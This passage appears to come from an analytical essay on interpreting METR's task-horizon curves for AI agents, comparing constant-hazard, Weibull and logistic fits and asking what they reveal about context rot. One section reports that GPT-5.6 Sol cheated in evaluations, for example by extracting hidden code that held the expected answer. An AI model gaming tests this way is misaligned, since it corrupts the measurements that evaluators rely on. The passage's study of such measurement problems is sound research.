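Wang and colleagues also describe a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability *r*, fails for good with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated. They set *q* to 0.03 and *b* to 0.05 as an illustration, without estimating either from data. With these values, raising *r* from 0 to 0.25 increases the probability of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. The table adds survival probabilities for two intermediate values of *r*, calculated from the same model.

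| Recovery rate *r* | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 58% |

In this model, the error rate *q* can affect long-run survival as much as the recovery rate does. With no recovery, halving *q* gives a survival of 31%, the same as a recovery rate of 0.05. Cutting *q* to a tenth gives 79%, more than a recovery rate of 0.25 does. Wang and colleagues conclude that survival depends mainly on the recovery rate, which is true for the values they varied.

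Their annotated runs can't be used to estimate a realistic value for *r*. None of the agents' responses in the 95 runs fully removed the effects of the fault, but the sample included only failed runs, so it left out any agent that repaired its mistake and succeeded.

In this model, a delay between error and failure can also look like context rot. With no recovery, the hazard of irreversible failure is zero at step 1, because no run is contaminated yet. It rises to about 1.0% at step 10, 1.6% at step 20 and 2.3% at step 40 as more of the surviving runs become contaminated. In a log, the agent would seem to become less reliable as its context grows, although *q* and *b* never change. Dating the same runs by their first error would give a constant hazard of 3%.

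## How to read task-horizon curves

The best-known curves of agent performance come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They show how often a model succeeds on tasks of different lengths, but not when each run failed. Because success falls as length rises, the curves look like survival curves, and some analysts have treated them that way.

### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single-step questions that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 are software tasks that take between 1 minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour machine learning research tasks. The shortest example is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to write code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

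The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person 1 hour and another 4 hours counts as 2 hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. Their formula is equivalent to

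success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds on 67% of 30-minute tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. In a January post on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, which lowers its left end.

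The curve can also fit the data poorly in the middle of its range. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of one-to-two-hour tasks, yet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

### What the horizontal axis measures

The horizontal axis shows how long tasks take people, not agent steps, running time or tokens. METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls the horizon "a measure of the difficulty of a task" and says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A task that takes people two hours therefore has no fixed number of agent steps, and the number varies between models.

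Longer tasks on this axis usually need more steps and fill more context, but they also need different skills. The shell script question needs one answer and almost no context. Speeding up the trading program needs specialised knowledge of graphics processors as well as many rounds of testing. Lower success on the second task could come from any of these differences.

Tasks of the same length also vary greatly in difficulty. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its estimated horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate near 50% for tasks of this length therefore poorly predicts whether GPT-5 will succeed on a particular one.

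The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Thirty-minute tasks presumably need more steps than two-minute ones, so either the extra steps hardly lowered the models' success rates or the longer tasks were easier in some other way.

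How long a task takes depends on who does it. In Kwa and colleagues' tests on fixing METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project.

Other features of a task can matter more than its length. Horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work, which METR attributes partly to poor perception. Kwa and colleagues found that, at a given task length, models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or an environment that changes during the task.

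METR excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and it does not count a search through 10 million words as a long task. Joined questions and padded prompts, which help isolate context length, are therefore not long tasks in METR's sense. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where someone can make sense of each new problem only if they know what they have already tried.

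### The horizon as a half-life

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life, which is the 50% horizon. This is the compounding formula with minutes of human time in place of steps.

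Under this model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the estimates.

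Ord argued that the constant-hazard curve fit METR's data roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. He suggested that a constant hazard could arise because a task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. He took this as indirect evidence that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

The data contain no subtasks, so a good fit would not have established that mechanism. Ord presented the idea as suggestive and asked for a formal comparison with other curves.

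### Hamilton's declining hazard

Gus Hamilton (2026) made such a comparison in January 2026, using the Weibull distribution, a standard tool in survival analysis:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*L*)^*K*).

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *L* is the length at which that chance has fallen to 37%. The shape parameter *K* determines how the hazard changes as *t* grows. If *K* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If *K* is above 1, the hazard rises, as it would under context rot if nothing else changed. If *K* is below 1, the hazard falls.

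Hamilton found *K* below 1 for every model. *K* was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people attempting the same tasks. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but *K* didn't fall consistently as models improved. Hamilton concluded that agents get better as they go on, rather than accumulating errors and getting worse.

The analysis persuaded Ord, who withdrew his hypothesis in February. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he noted that *K* was significantly below 1 for every model. Agents do better than his half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

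The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve each fitted better for seven of the 14 language models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Their predictions differ mainly for very short and very long tasks. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic one, and the data aren't sufficient to determine which is right.

### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

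On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If the hazard rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about 93 minutes. The observed ratio is 0.09.

Under the Weibull curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.322^(1/*K*), so

*K* = ln(0.322) / ln(0.093) ≈ 0.48.

With this value, the hazard falls by about 30% each time the task length doubles. The table shows the horizons for Opus 4.5 under three curves. All three share the 50% horizon, and the last two also share the 80% horizon.

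| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, *K* = 0.48 | Logistic, β = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 80% | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 27 min |
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 10% | 16 hours | 59 hours | 206 hours |

The Weibull and logistic curves reach 10% at very different lengths, but no METR task in that suite is longer than 30 hours. At 30 hours, the two curves predict success rates of 19% and 26%, a difference too small to detect with a handful of tasks.

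The value of 0.48 is also uncertain. On METR's larger suite, introduced in January 2026, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 320 minutes. METR's Thomas Kwa, in a discussion under *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, gave 42 minutes as the 80% horizon of what he thought was the same model. Those figures imply a *K* of about 0.56. Hamilton's direct fit to the task results also gave Opus 4.5 a *K* similar to that of other models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise. He had expected a value closer to the human one because of the wide gap between the model's 50% and 80% horizons.

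### Why a declining hazard does not mean growing reliability

METR's data contain one result per run, plotted at the full length of the task, unlike a medical study that follows the same patients from month to month. Reading the curve as the survival of a single run assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as risky as a whole one-hour task, which the data can't test. A *K* below 1 means that success falls more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hazard. Because this compares different tasks, it doesn't show whether risk changes between the early and late steps of a run.

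Hamilton acknowledges that difficulty and human time are almost inseparable in these data. Ord had also warned in his first essay that pooling tasks with different constant hazards would make the hazard appear to decline, through a selection effect. For example, an even mix of tasks with half-lives of 1 hour and 30 hours has an 80%-to-50% ratio of 0.19. That corresponds to a *K* of about 0.69, well within Hamilton's range, although no task's hazard changes.

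The same objection applies to the comparison with people. METR's human results pool many people of different ability, which can lower *K* without anyone becoming more reliable during a task. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting errors, and they may be, but the low human *K* is weak evidence for that.

#### Errors in the task lengths

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because they place some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. For lengths that researchers estimated without a successful human attempt, the factor is about 4. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one of the contributor's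 tasks at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

#### The choice of a logistic curve

If the logistic curve is read as a survival curve, its formula makes the hazard eventually fall as tasks get longer, regardless of the data. When β is 1 or less, as for Opus 4.5, the hazard falls from the start.

The curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts almost certain success on the shortest ones, so a few failures there can flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

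The table compares this test with two other analyses of Opus 4.6 in the same post. The horizons are approximate, and some are calculated from the percentage changes that METR reports. The last two columns are calculated from the horizons.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard logistic curve | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 0.49 |
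| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | 2 h | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| The same slope for every model | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 40 min | 1 h 15 min | 0.17 | 0.63 |

The implied *K* stays below 1 in every row, so none of these choices explains the whole decline. But *K* ranges from 0.49 to 0.75, so the shape depends considerably on the analysis. Differences between models are even less informative. In METR's tests, giving every model the same slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other method it tried. The unusually wide gap between Opus 4.5's horizons may therefore be mostly chance.

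A software mistake also contributed. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. The original Opus 4.5 figures came from that procedure.

### The current figures and their limits

In January 2026, METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them. Changing the suite changed some models' horizons substantially. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

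METR's March correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, but it would be 7 hours 11 minutes using only METR's private tasks. Almost all of this difference came from a few public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and concluded that a small number of tasks can greatly affect a horizon estimate.

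In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's suite has few tasks that long and none over 30 hours, so the right-hand end of a strong model's curve depends mostly on the shape METR chose to fit.

A different problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores runs that involve cheating.

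| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the ones that matter most for a model this capable. An agent that finds the answer in hidden code also skips much of the work that the human time represents, so its run may be short even though the task counts as long.

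*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Longer tasks should make long time horizons easier to estimate, but if the longest tasks are also the most open-ended, it will be even harder to tell why success falls.

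The 80% horizons are more disputed than the 50% ones. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates two meanings of 80% success. An agent might succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a randomly chosen task of that length. Very hard tasks make the second horizon much shorter. For the model that Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, the two horizons were about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, and METR's figure of 42 minutes fell between them.

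Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the second meaning. A statistician who works with METR had used a similar approach and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that the 5-minute figure was so low because the reanalysis treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

Trends across models are more robust than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the times humans took to complete the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR's stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which could affect the trend, but this has not been tested.

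### What a curve can say about context rot

A fall in success on longer tasks isn't evidence of context rot, even if the curve is steep. A shallow curve or a *K* below 1 isn't evidence against it either, because differences between tasks and errors in the human completion times can hide a hazard that rises during a run.

Longer horizons in newer models don't show that those models handle long contexts better. Ord points out that cutting the hazard by some factor at every task length stretches all the horizons by the same factor. Fewer mistakes per step would have that effect even if long contexts did as much harm as before. Kwa and colleagues found that repeating failed actions accounted for 12 of 31 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model but only 2 of 32 by o1. Failures from giving up early rose from 8 to 16. These changes could reflect less self-conditioning or better problem-solving, and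 the comparison didn't control for context length.

A reader can infer from a task-horizon curve how often a model, in METR's harness, succeeds on self-contained tasks like METR's. That success rate already includes any harm from context that builds up during the task, so lowering a published horizon to allow for context rot would count the same harm twice. However, the horizons could be too optimistic for an agent that starts a task with a long history from earlier work, because METR's tasks need no such history.

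METR could measure the effect of context length by running the same model on the same tasks with and without padding, or with different limits on how much history the harness keeps. It has already made a similar comparison between two versions of its evaluation software. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. But when METR compared success task by task, the difference was statistically significant. The same paired comparison could reveal an effect of context length even if the confidence intervals of the two horizons overlapped.
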